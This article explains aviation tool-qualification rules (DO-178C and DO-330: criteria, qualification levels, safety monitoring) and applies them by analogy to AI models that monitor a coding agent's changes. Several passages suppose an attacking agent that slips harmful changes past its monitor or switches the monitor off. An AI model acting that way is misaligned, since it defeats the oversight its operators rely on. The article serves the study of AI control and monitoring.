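# DO-330 tool qualification levels and AI models used as monitors

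## How do DO-178C and DO-330 decide how much evidence a tool needs?

DO-178C and DO-330 are guidance documents for civil aircraft software. DO-178C sets out what a developer must do, and what records it must keep, before an aviation authority accepts software for use on aircraft. DO-330 covers the programs that developers use to build and check that software, such as code generators, test runners and code checkers. RTCA, an American standards body, issued both on 13 December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued equivalent texts the next month as ED-12C and ED-215. When a program takes over part of an engineer's job, the two documents determine how much evidence is needed that it does the job properly. The amount depends mostly on what the program could do wrong. A program that writes code for the aircraft needs a great deal of evidence, while one that can at worst overlook somebody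 else's mistake usually needs little.

Companies that use AI to write software face a similar question. Suppose a company lets a capable AI agent change the code of its live service. Engineers used to read every change before it went live, but now a smaller model that the company trusts does this instead. The smaller model is an AI monitor, which is an AI model that reads another model's actions or output and flags or blocks what looks harmful. The coding agent is the monitored model, the more capable model whose work the monitor checks. Usually the worst anyone expects from the agent is an ordinary bug. If it deliberately tries to cause harm without the monitor flagging it, it is called an attacking model. The monitor writes none of the company's code, so it seems that the only thing it can do wrong, apart from holding up good work, is miss something. Aviation requires relatively little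 evidence for tools of that kind.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises DO-178C and DO-330 as one acceptable way to meet the airworthiness rules in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Neither document is law, and an applicant may propose another way, but an applicant who chooses this one has to follow it in every respect that applies. The European regulator, EASA, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety.

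### Failure conditions, software levels and certification credit

The reasoning starts with the aircraft, before anyone picks a tool. Safety engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions went wrong. The resulting state of the aircraft and the people aboard is called a failure condition, and the engineers class each one by severity. The software is then assigned a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A is the strictest and covers software whose failure could lead to the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover software whose failure has progressively milder possible consequences.

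A software level determines which DO-178C objectives the developer must satisfy and what evidence must exist for each. It does not set a maximum failure rate for the software. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to the changes between the two editions, gives examples of how widely the levels can differ. At level A, if the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) adds machine code that nobody can trace back to the source, the developer must verify the added code separately. At level D, the developer need not submit the source code as certification evidence.

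When the developer has done the work for an objective, it claims certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that an activity or a tool has satisfied a required objective. For example, one objective is that the source code conforms to the project's coding standard, the rules for how programmers may write code. The developer can earn the credit by having engineers read the code against the rules, or by running a program that checks the rules automatically and claiming credit based on its report. If the developer relies on the program, the authority needs some reason to believe the report, and tool qualification provides it.

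### When a tool needs qualification

The European edition of DO-330, EUROCAE's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2012), defines a tool broadly, as a computer program, or a functional part of one, that helps people develop, transform, test or analyse other software. An aircraft project uses many such tools, and most of them never go through qualification.

An applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, breaks this decision into steps. If the applicant does not use the tool to show compliance with any objective, the tool does not need qualification. A tool that could introduce an error into the software does not need it either if someone verifies the output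 independently of the tool. If the tool could only fail to detect an error, the independent check must also confirm the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates for the applicant to avoid qualification. The applicant must qualify the tool in all other cases.

The extra condition on checking tools matters because their output is hard to verify. An engineer can read the code that a code generator produces, but a checker usually just reports that it found nothing. To verify that report, the engineer has to look for the errors, which means doing the checker's job again. The company with the coding agent has the same problem. If its staff carefully review every change the monitor flags, they have verified its alarms but not its decisions to let other changes through. To avoid qualification under aviation's rule, they would have to read those changes too, and the monitor would save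 them very little work.

At this stage, whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether another activity checks its output, not on how dangerous the tool would be on its own. An error in a compiler, for example, could do great harm because the compiler produces the instructions that run on the aircraft. But a typical project does not qualify its compiler, the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes, because the developer tests the finished software and those tests exercise the compiler's output.

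A tool is qualified for a particular use on a particular project. The Forum quotes DO-178C's definition of tool qualification as the process for obtaining certification credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". Vendors therefore cannot sell a tool that counts as qualified everywhere. Many sell a package of evidence with their product, but buyers still have to show that the evidence fits their own setting and purpose.

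Under DO-178C, tool qualification aims to give the applicant at least as much confidence as the process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, reports that members of the joint committee that wrote the documents believed automated tools can be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. They wanted to encourage such tools, provided developers could show that the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. The coding agent's monitor would be compared with the engineers who used to read the changes. This comparison is hard to make because few companies know what share of harmful changes their own reviewers would have caught, and even fewer know it for changes whose author was trying to evade review.

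### The three criteria and the level table

If a tool needs qualification, section 12.2.2 of DO-178C gives three criteria for classifying it by the harm it could do.

Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error into the airborne software because their output becomes part of it. The standard example is an automatic code generator, which turns engineers' diagrams of the behaviour they want into source code that nobody then compares with the diagrams. If the generator mistranslates a diagram, the mistake goes into the aircraft. Pothon calls code generators, including similar tools that generate configuration files, the principal and perhaps the only example of criterion 1 tools.

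Criterion 2 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error and whose result the developer also uses to justify eliminating or reducing other verification or development work. For example, a developer might run a proof tool, which shows mathematically that code has some property for every possible input, and claim credit for having verified the source code. The tool falls under criterion 2 if the developer also uses the proof to justify dropping tests for the same property, because those tests can no longer catch an error that the tool misses. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives another example, in which a team uses a qualified code generator, tests the model from which the code is generated, and on that basis reduces its verification of the code. The tool that tests the model then meets criterion 2.

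Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error, within the scope of its intended use, and whose result the developer does not use to justify reducing or skipping other work. The coding-standard checker, for example, reads source code, reports breaches of the rules, and earns credit only for the objective that the code conforms to the standard. Every other check on the code goes ahead as before. Criterion 3 also covers some tools that generate material, such as one Pothon mentions that writes test procedures from test cases. The procedures may contain mistakes, but they are not part of the airborne software, so the worst result is a poor test that lets an error through.

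The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). The five levels range from TQL-1, which requires the most evidence, to TQL-5, which requires the least.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, with other work cut on the strength of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
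| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For a code generator, the required evidence increases with each step up in software level. For a tool under criterion 2, it increases only once, between levels C and B. For a plain checker, it stays the same at every level, so a coding-standard checker for level A software, the most critical on the aircraft, gets the same TQL-5 as one for level D software. The severity of the possible accident governs nearly everything else in DO-178C, but it doesn't affect the TQL when the tool can only miss errors and the developer keeps its other checks. The standard is more lenient here because an error has to exist already before a checker can miss it, and other activities may still find it.

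A tool that can miss errors but not insert them never needs a qualification level stricter than TQL-4, whatever the developer claims for it. That is the least strict level for a tool that can insert errors, such as a code generator used on level D software, the least severe of the four software levels.

The table leaves a little room for judgement. DO-178B, the previous edition, had a note on when an applicant could reduce the qualification level, but developers found it hard to apply. An appendix to DO-330 replaces the note with a question-and-answer entry based on the same two considerations: how significant the claimed credit is, and how likely it is that other activities would have detected the same errors. The second consideration is the principle behind the whole scheme. The applicant must coordinate closely with the authority and include the proposed level in its certification plan.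 Pothon doubts that the new entry will be easier to use.

### From two classes to three criteria

DO-178B (1992) divided tools into two classes. A development tool was one that could introduce an error into the software without anyone verifying its output, and the developer had to apply the same objectives to it as to the airborne software it helped to make. A verification tool was one that could fail to detect an error, and the developer only had to show that it met its operational requirements under normal operating conditions.

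Pothon records two complaints about this arrangement. The first was that the names suggested functions that the tools did not always have. The test-procedure writer above, for example, produces something but cannot put an error into the aircraft. The second was that objectives for flying software fitted development tools badly. A stack overflow, in which a program runs out of a certain kind of working memory, can be dangerous in flight but does not have the same consequences in a tool on an engineer's desk. Developers and authorities disagreed about what the airborne objectives meant for a desktop program.

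RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in December 2004 to revise DO-178B and its companion documents. The committee believed that DO-178B had struck a good balance between effort and confidence, and it aimed to improve the text "without raising the bar". It replaced the two tool categories, development and verification, with three criteria based on a tool's possible effect. Criterion 1 covers the former development tools. Criteria 2 and 3 divide the former verification tools according to the credit the developer claims.

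The committee divided them because of how DO-178C expects developers to find errors. Verification uses a series of filters: a reviewer reads the code, a checker scans it, and testers run it. An error that gets past one filter may be caught by the next, so no single filter has to be very good. A developer who uses a tool's result to justify removing a later filter is claiming that the later filter would have found nothing more. That is a much bigger claim than saying the tool checks the coding standard, but the old rules required no more evidence for it. The committee therefore moved such tools from the lightest level to TQL-4 when the software is at level A or B.

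The requirements for these tools did increase, as the regulators' transition rules show. When a company wants to declare older software equivalent to DO-178C, it can keep using its DO-178B process for any verification tool that now needs only TQL-5. If the tool now needs TQL-4, the FAA circular directs the company to requalify it under DO-330. The same tool, doing the same job, can therefore need new evidence because of what the company concludes from its output.

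A developer can also reduce the evidence a tool needs by claiming less credit for it. For example, a developer may be unable to get the design information that TQL-4 requires, perhaps because the tool's vendor will not release it. Pothon explains that the developer may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but can then claim credit only for what the tool checks directly. The developer must then run the tests it had hoped to drop.

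The finer division applies only to tools used in the airborne software's own life cycle. Developers also use tools to help qualify other tools, and the DO-330 rules for these tools use something like the old two classes. A tool that could insert an error into the tool being qualified gets the same level as that tool. A tool that could only fail to detect an error in it gets TQL-5, and criterion 2 does not apply. Criterion 2 is thus a later correction to the more basic distinction between inserting errors and missing them.

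### What the difference amounts to

DO-330 has 76 objectives that apply at TQL-1. Only 14 of them apply at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which says most tools are TQL-5. The Forum published the figures to reassure developers of uncrewed aircraft that DO-330 is less daunting than it looks, after they had complained that tool qualification limited their choice of tools and held back innovation.

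Counting objectives gives only a rough idea of the gap, since one objective may take an afternoon and another a year. A clearer difference is that at TQL-5 the applicant doesn't have to produce any evidence of how the tool was built. The Forum calls this a full black-box approach. The developer using the tool writes down what it has to do in their own setting (the Tool Operational Requirements) and shows that it does so. Pothon points out that a user can therefore qualify an off-the-shelf checker at this level without any data from the company that made it. The committee wanted this so as not to discourage people from using verification tools.

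At the most demanding level, the applicant has to provide evidence of how the tool was developed. According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes an effort similar to that for the airborne software, with plans, requirements, design, code and tests for the generator, and reviews of each. The intermediate levels require progressively less. Even TQL-4, one step above the least demanding level, calls for requirements that describe every function of the tool, some description of its architecture, and verification that the tool meets those requirements.

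DO-330 divides the work of qualification between the tool's developer and its user. Its lists of objectives resemble those in DO-178C, with one extra table for the user, who must establish the need for qualification, define the operational requirements, install the tool where it will run, and check it there. Most of the TQL-5 objectives come from that table. A company that buys its monitor from an AI laboratory could therefore, in principle, gather nearly all of the TQL-5 evidence itself, from outside the laboratory, though such evidence may not be worth much for an AI model.

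### Revisions, and use outside aviation

The 2011 texts of DO-178C and DO-330 are still the current editions in December 2026. In February 2021 EUROCAE published *ED-215 Corr 1* (2021), which fixes minor editorial errors in its edition of DO-330. EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) accompanied a decision about which documents in the DO-178C family to update. The working group's current projects, listed in EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards*, include a new edition of the tool document, ED-215A, which is in draft with a target date of 30 June 2029. The group is also redrafting the volume of supporting information, for the same date, and the supplement on model-based development, for 2030. It lists no successor to DO-178C itself. EUROCAE and RTCA work on these texts together and publish them as technical equivalents, so an American DO-330A should appear alongside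 ED-215A.

The FAA is preparing a new version of its software circular, according to a June 2026 status report (FAA, 2026). It ties that version to DO-395, a planned supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. The criteria and the level table therefore remain as the committee wrote them in 2011, before anyone used language models to write or check code. The next edition of the tool document is at least two and a half years away.

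The coding agent's employer does not build aircraft, but it can still use DO-330, because the committee kept the tool document separate from DO-178C so that other industries could adopt it. Pothon mentions space, automotive and medical systems as candidates. A tool vendor could then follow one qualification process and sell into several markets. The separation works because DO-330 contains only the objectives for each of the five levels. The three criteria and the table that determine a tool's level are in DO-178C, and they bind only those who use DO-178C.

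An industry that wants to use DO-330 needs its own governing document. According to Pothon, that document must declare that DO-330 applies, define criteria for sorting tools, and use those criteria, with other considerations if necessary, to assign the levels. An appendix to DO-330 offers the corresponding section from the standard for ground-based air traffic software as an example, but other industries don't have to copy it. DO-330 would allow people who write rules for AI monitors to keep the aviation table as it is, or to require TQL-1 for a tool whose only possible failure is missing errors if that tool is the last safeguard between a capable model and a live system.

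## Why does a tool that can only miss errors get a lighter level?

For level A software, a code generator needs TQL-1, but a coding-standard checker needs only TQL-5. DO-178C and DO-330 contain parts of the reasoning for this difference, but neither gives all of it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, rewrites both documents as assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a conclusion about safety. It describes the logic linking the three criteria to the levels as implicit.

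The lighter-level argument holds that a tool which can only miss errors needs less assurance than one that can insert them. It seems to need five premises:

1. An error must first arise in a separate process that tries to avoid errors.
2. What the tool misses is unrelated to which errors arise.
3. Other checks remain, and they may catch what the tool misses.
4. The tool cannot alter the product.
5. The tool is at least as dependable as the activity it replaces.

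Most of these premises have some basis in the standards. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes DO-178B's basic planning principle that developers should choose methods, tools and languages that limit the opportunity for errors, and then verification methods that detect any that remain. This supports premise 1, although DO-178B presents it as planning advice and not as a reason for giving a tool a particular level. The same part of DO-178B supports premise 3, since it advises developers to combine tools so that they can be confident one part of the environment would detect an error introduced by another. Pothon calls the use of several verification filters one of DO-178C's main principles.

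Premise 4 follows from the criteria, because any tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software falls under criterion 1. Premise 5 is the stated aim of tool qualification. That aim applies to code generators as much as to checkers, so it alone doesn't explain why checkers need less evidence.

Premise 2 and the combination of the five premises into one argument are both reconstructions. The closest written guidance to Premise 2 covers a narrower case, in which a qualified tool verifies the output of an unqualified one. In that case, an appendix to DO-330 advises the applicant to avoid a common-cause error, where a single fault makes two supposedly separate items fail together. According to Pothon, the applicant can do this by using separate development teams or dissimilar technical approaches.

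### A model of escaped errors

A small formula, which appears in neither document, shows how the premises fit together.

escaped errors = N × m × r

N is the number of errors that the developers introduce, m is the tool's average miss rate over the mix of errors it was tested on, and r is the share of the errors reaching the remaining checks that those checks all miss. Suppose programmers introduce 100 errors of the kind a checker looks for, the checker misses 5% of them, and the remaining checks miss 20% of those that reach them. Then one error escapes (100 × 5% × 20% = 1).

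Suppose also that the later checks are a review, which misses 40% of errors, and a round of testing, which misses half of what the review lets through. Together they miss 20%. The table shows what happens if the checker fails completely or the developer drops some of these later checks.

| Situation | N | m | r | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker works, all later checks remain | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1 |
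| Checker catches nothing, all later checks remain | 100 | 100% | 20% | 20 |
| Checker works, developer drops the testing | 100 | 5% | 40% | 2 |
| Checker works, developer drops both later checks | 100 | 5% | 100% | 5 |
| Checker catches nothing, developer drops both later checks | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The second row gives most of the reason for a lighter level. If the checker fails completely, 20 errors escape, the same number as if the developer had never used it. Its failure can do no more damage than that, because the programmers determine N and the later checks determine r. A code generator has no such limit. If it mistranslates one common construct, it can put the same mistake in hundreds of places, however carefully the engineers drew the diagrams.

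A checker usually replaces a person. If the code has 20 errors and the engineers who used to read it missed 10% of them, two escaped. A tool that misses 5% is an improvement, but one that misses 20% lets four escape. The aircraft then has more errors than before, even though the tool inserted none. The argument for a lighter level therefore needs the premise about dependability as well as the one about not altering the product.

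Criterion 2 applies when the developer uses the tool's result to justify cutting other work, which raises r. To keep escaped errors at one, the developer would need a checker that misses 2.5% of errors instead of 5% if it dropped the testing, or 1% if it dropped both later checks. The extra evidence at TQL-4 gives the authority more reason to believe that m is low. However, the step up from TQL-5 is the same whether the developer drops a few tests or a whole activity.

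### When the averages cannot be multiplied

Multiplying m by r assumes that the errors the checker misses are no harder for the later checks to catch than any other errors. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues examined this assumption mathematically in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) and found that the value of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and on the dependence between them.

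The dependence can change how many errors escape even when m and r stay the same. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors are subtle and 90 are plain. The checker misses half of the subtle errors and none of the plain ones, so it misses five in all and m is 5%. The later checks would miss 20 of the 100 if they worked alone, so r is 20%. If those 20 include all ten subtle errors, all five that the checker missed escape, instead of one. If the 20 are all plain errors, none escape.

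The general formula is N × (m × r + c), where c is the covariance, across all the errors, between the checker's chance of missing an error and the later checks' chance of missing it. The covariance is positive when the checker and the later checks tend to miss the same errors and negative when they tend to miss different ones. In the example, it is 0.04 in the bad case and −0.01 in the good one.

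If a developer applies the same technique twice, c cannot be negative, so assuming independence understates the miss rate whenever some errors are harder to find than others. For example, running the same coding-standard checker again on the same code finds nothing new. Under the simple formula, the miss rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but it stays at 5%. Different techniques can give a better result than independence would, so Littlewood and colleagues favour diversity. Aviation's mix of reviews, analysis and tests fits this advice, although nobody can determine c from a project plan.

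The figure for m depends on a similar assumption, that the mix of errors stays the same. The checker in the example misses 5% because one error in ten is subtle. If a team adopts an unfamiliar language feature and 40 of its 100 errors are subtle, the same checker misses 20%, and four errors escape even if r stays at 20%. On an ordinary project the mix can change like this by accident, but nobody is deliberately shifting it towards errors the tool misses.

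### The two grounds for lowering a level

Under DO-178B, an applicant could argue for holding a development tool to a lower level than the software it helped produce, such as level B instead of A. Kornecki observes that the guidelines did not specify how to justify the reduction. Such reductions are now covered by FAQ D.2 in DO-330's appendix, which relies on two considerations that both correspond to parts of the model.

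One consideration is the significance of the activity that the tool removes or automates. Checking the indentation of source code matters less than checking that the finished program meets its requirements. The model represents part of this significance with N, the number of errors that depend on the activity to be detected. Significance also depends on how much harm each error could do, but the formula ignores this because it counts all errors equally.

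The other is the likelihood that other activities would have detected the same errors, which an average detection rate doesn't establish. An applicant might show that the project's tests catch 80% of all errors, which makes r 20% on average. In the bad case above, the later checks have that same average and catch none of the errors that the checker misses. The applicant therefore has to show how well the other activities catch the errors that this tool misses. That requires knowing something about the tool's weaknesses, and at TQL-5 the applicant may have no information about how the tool works internally.

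Both considerations can also justify a lower level for a tool that inserts errors, since an inserted error still has to get past the later checks. Unlike that tool, the checker does not add to N.

### Faults in real checking tools

Researchers have tested checking tools much more heavily than most users do, and their results are relevant to several of the premises. The most detailed study concerns formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. The team read the code and documentation, disturbed the network and file system while the servers ran, and checked whether bugs from one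 system also occurred in the others.

The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in how the systems carried out their protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many known bugs of that kind, so this is fairly good evidence that a verification tool can be more dependable than the ordinary work it replaces.

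A bug in NuBuild, the build tool used by IronFleet's developers, shows how such a tool can fail. NuBuild ran the verifier on each source file and compiled the file if it passed, but it read only the first message in the verifier's report. If the prover, the component that does the logical reasoning, crashed, the notice came in a later message. NuBuild then accepted and built any program without a warning, even one that asserted something false. The researchers noticed because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. A shortage of memory could also crash it occasionally.

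During such a crash, the miss rate m is 100%, but an average measured while the tool was working normally would not reveal this. A sensible TQL-5 test would run at least one deliberately wrong program on the installed tool. That could have exposed the fault caused by the libraries, but probably not the one caused by a memory shortage. Fonseca and colleagues report that all the critical tool bugs were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. They recommend that developers routinely make verification fail on purpose to check whether the tools detect it.

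NuBuild both checked code and produced the program that would run, so it also shows why the premise that the tool cannot alter the product needs checking. DO-330 allows an applicant to qualify such a tool's functions at different levels only if there is protection, a mechanism that stops one function from adversely affecting another.

The other bugs show why the remaining checks matter. The verifier could not catch the 11 shim-layer bugs because that code was outside the proof. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch off the handling of duplicate requests, and the program still passed because the specification did not mention duplicates. Even a verifier that works perfectly will miss every error of these kinds, so only another check can find them. The study covers only three research prototypes, and the researchers advise care in generalising from so few bugs.

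Many verifiers pass their hardest problems to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any set of values can make a logical formula true. The formula typically describes an input that would break the desired property. If a soundness bug makes the solver wrongly find no such input, the verifier reports a proof and misses the error. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of testing two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4, with formulas made by swapping operators in existing ones. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, including 184 soundness bugs. Of the 819, 489 occurred in the solvers' default modes.

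In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), a second team found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in three mature solvers. None of the existing formulas the team started from had triggered these bugs, so a user who tested a solver only on those formulas would have missed them. Newer versions have faults too. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, CVC4's successor, using a language model to write programs that generate test formulas. Developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and fixed 40.

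Static analysers, which look for defects in code without running it, have similar problems. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) presents a method that runs several analysers on the same code and looks for one that disagrees with the rest. The method found missed errors or false alarms in most of the analysers. It relies on disagreement because sorting an analyser's warnings into true and false by hand would take considerable effort, and finding the errors it missed would take even more.

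These counts are not miss rates, because the researchers ran huge numbers of odd formulas to find their bugs, and an ordinary project might never trigger one. The studies do show that m is above zero even for tools with a sound mathematical basis, and that users seldom know its value. They also give some support to premise 2, that misses are unrelated to the errors that arise. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which cvc5 failed only when the formula contained a quantifier that had almost no effect on the formula's meaning. A programmer's mistake is unlikely to coincide with a bug like that unless the programmer is an adversary, an exception that Fonseca and colleagues mention in passing.

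The support is weaker for new features. Sun and colleagues found that recent extensions to the solvers are a source of bugs, and programmers may well make more mistakes with unfamiliar features too. Errors and misses could then cluster around the same features without anyone intending it.

### Tool classes in other industries

Other safety standards also sort tools by the harm they could do, but not all of them distinguish tools that can insert an error from tools that can only miss one. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) observed that the standards had no common approach to qualifying tools and differed in how much importance they gave it.

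IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, comes closest to aviation's approach, with three classes of software development tools. T1 covers tools whose output cannot contribute to the running program, such as text editors. T2 covers testing and verification tools, which can fail to reveal a defect in the program but cannot create one. T3 covers tools whose output does contribute to the program, such as compilers.

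According to AbsInt, a vendor of code-analysis tools, T2 and T3 tools both need a specification of their behaviour, but only T3 tools need evidence that they meet it. That evidence can come from validation or from a record of successful use. IEC 61508 therefore requires less evidence for checkers than DO-330 does, since even at TQL-5 the user has to show that the tool meets its operational requirements. IEC 61508 also has no class that corresponds to criterion 2, so a T2 tool stays in T2 however much other work the developer drops because of its results.

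The European railway standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and kept the same three classes. According to AbsInt, EN 50128 requires mostly the same evidence about tools as IEC 61508. One way to gain confidence in a tool is to build in functions that prevent or detect its own errors, for example with redundant code. UL (2024), a testing and certification company, associates this method with EN 50128.

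Unlike DO-330, ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, gives introducing an error and failing to detect one equal weight when rating tool impact. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* defines tool impact as the possibility that a malfunctioning tool could do either. The standard also rates tool error detection, which is how confident one can be that other measures would prevent or detect the malfunction. Together, the two ratings give one of three tool confidence levels, and a tool at the lowest level needs no qualification.

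The road-vehicle scheme therefore gives a tool a lighter level when other checks would catch its errors, but not merely because the tool cannot alter the product. A code generator may need no qualification if engineers test its output thoroughly. If nothing else would reveal the errors a checker misses, the checker can receive the same confidence level as a code generator whose output nobody examines.

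## What level would an AI monitor be given?

Applying DO-178C and DO-330 to the coding agent is an analogy, because RTCA and EUROCAE did not write them for AI monitors. The level table starts from the worst failure the product could contribute to, so the analogy needs an assumption about how bad that failure could be. Suppose hospitals depend on the company's live service, and the worst change the agent could make would be as grave as the loss of an aircraft. The service then corresponds to level A software.

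Tool qualification in aviation covers one use at a time, so the same monitor can get very different levels in different jobs, even if the model doesn't change. The monitor might review code before release, either alongside the engineers or in their place. It might rewrite the agent's code or label training data. It might read logs after the agent has acted, or block the agent's actions as they happen.

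### Reviewing code before release

Suppose the monitor reads every change before it goes live and the engineers continue their own review. The company claims credit for one check that only the monitor makes, such as confirming that no change sends patient data to an outside address. The monitor falls under criterion 3 and gets TQL-5 because it can miss a harmful change but cannot create one, and the engineers may notice what it missed. If the company claims no credit for the monitor's verdicts, the monitor needs no qualification.

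Now suppose the company tells the engineers to stop reading changes that the monitor has passed. The monitor then falls under criterion 2 and gets TQL-4. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that DO-178B treated verification tools more lightly because developers had traditionally not used them to justify dropping other work, but this company is using its monitor to justify dropping the engineers' review of those changes.

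The company could dispute this. Criterion 2 applies when a tool's result justifies cutting work other than the work the tool automates. The company might argue that the monitor automates the engineers' review, so no other work has been cut and criterion 3 applies. Aviation accepts this reasoning for a coding-standard checker, which replaces engineers who used to check the code against the same rules.

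But engineers who read a change notice ordinary bugs, confusing code and designs that will cause trouble later, as well as sabotage. A monitor instructed to flag only harmful changes replaces one part of that review, and the rest is lost if the engineers stop reading. That puts the monitor under criterion 2. To get the lower level, TQL-5, the company would have to write Tool Operational Requirements as broad as the review it wants to drop, and then show that the monitor meets all of them.

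### Rewriting code and labelling training data

A company might let the monitor repair a suspicious change instead of rejecting it. Code the monitor wrote then goes into the service, so the monitor can insert an error. If nobody checks the rewritten code, the monitor falls under criterion 1 and gets TQL-1.

A monitor that only tells the agent why it rejected a change stays under criterion 3 because it contributes no code itself. The same is true of a coding-standard checker, even though programmers change the code in response to its reports.

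Training labels are harder to classify. Suppose the agent itself is the product, and the company trains the next version of it on the monitor's verdicts about which actions were harmful. Criterion 1 seems the better fit, with TQL-1, although the finished model contains none of these labels, which suggests criterion 3, as for the tool that writes test procedures. A generator that writes source code falls under criterion 1 even though the aircraft contains only the machine code compiled from it. Training turns labels into the model's parameters in a roughly similar way, and if the monitor consistently labels one kind of harmful action as harmless, the next agent may learn to take it.

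The company could avoid qualification by having people check the labels. It could also argue that tests of the finished product would expose the tool's mistakes, an argument aviation accepts for compilers. It would then have to show that its tests cover whatever wrong labels might have taught the model, which is much harder than testing a compiled program against its requirements.

### Reading logs afterwards

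A monitor that reads an agent's logs a day later cannot prevent the actions they record, but it still fits DO-330's definition of a tool because it analyses other software and is not part of the service. Its qualification level depends on what the company does with the results.

If engineers use the monitor's results only to decide where to look, the company claims no credit and the monitor needs no qualification. If the company presents a clean month of logs as evidence that the agent kept within its permissions, and keeps all its other checks, the monitor falls under criterion 3 and gets TQL-5. If the company uses the clean month to justify reviewing less of the agent's work, the monitor falls under criterion 2 and gets TQL-4.

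Speed also matters. A monitor that reads the logs every few seconds and can shut the agent down might stop an attack that takes several hours, but not one that takes a single command. If the company relies on the monitor to stop attacks in time, it serves as a live monitor.

### Blocking actions as they happen

A live monitor reads each action the agent proposes, such as a command or a database change, and allows or blocks it. It arguably isn't a tool, because it is a working part of the service, much as a warning system is part of an aircraft. The closest match in aviation is what DO-178C calls safety monitoring, where one function in the running system watches another for dangerous failures.

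The rule for safety monitoring in section 2.4.3 of DO-178C was carried over from section 2.3.3 of DO-178B, RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992). The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists the new section number and rates the amount of change as zero.

Under this rule, a developer who adds a safety monitor may lower the software level of the function it watches. The new level is the one that fits the loss of that function. RTCA attaches three conditions:

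1. The monitor's software takes the level of the most severe failure condition of the function it watches.
2. The developer assesses the monitor's fault coverage, to ensure that it will detect the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions.
3. The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor or the mechanism that makes the system safe.

The monitored function can have a lower level because the monitor changes how it fails. Rushby distinguishes between a function being lost, working incorrectly and doing something unintended, and notes that the last two are often more serious than the first. If other systems ignore the function's output whenever the monitor raises an alarm, those two kinds of failure become a loss of the function.

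Suppose an autopilot could crash the aircraft by steering wrongly, but the pilots would only have to fly by hand if it switched off. Its software would be level A without a monitor. If a monitor met the three conditions, the autopilot's software might drop to level D, while the monitor's software would be level A. According to Rushby, DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A and 28 for level D, so the developer would have far fewer objectives to meet for the autopilot.

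If the coding agent stops working, the engineers have to write the code themselves. This is usually only a nuisance, so the agent could also have a low level. The company would then need level A evidence for the monitor, and it is doubtful that a language model could meet any level.

The second condition requires a written list of the faults that the monitor must detect. The company has to show that the monitor detects these faults whenever it needs to, so catching 95% of harmful actions in a test would not be enough. The third condition fails if the agent can reach the servers that run the monitor, since the misbehaviour that the monitor is supposed to stop could include switching the monitor off.

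The table shows the result for each of the five uses. The last column shows the result if the worst outcome were only as serious as it is for level D software.

| Use of the monitor | Classification | Worst outcome as for level A | Worst outcome as for level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews code, engineers still review it | Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Reviews code, engineers stop | Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
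| Rewrites code or labels training data, nobody checks the result | Criterion 1 (arguable for labels) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Reads logs afterwards | Criterion 3, or criterion 2 if the company cuts other checks | TQL-5 or TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Blocks actions live | Safety monitoring | Software level A | Software level D |

Software levels and TQLs are separate scales. But Pothon observes that a code generator takes about as much work to qualify as the airborne software itself, which suggests that level A is much closer to TQL-1 than to TQL-5.

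### Why the live monitor gets the strictest level

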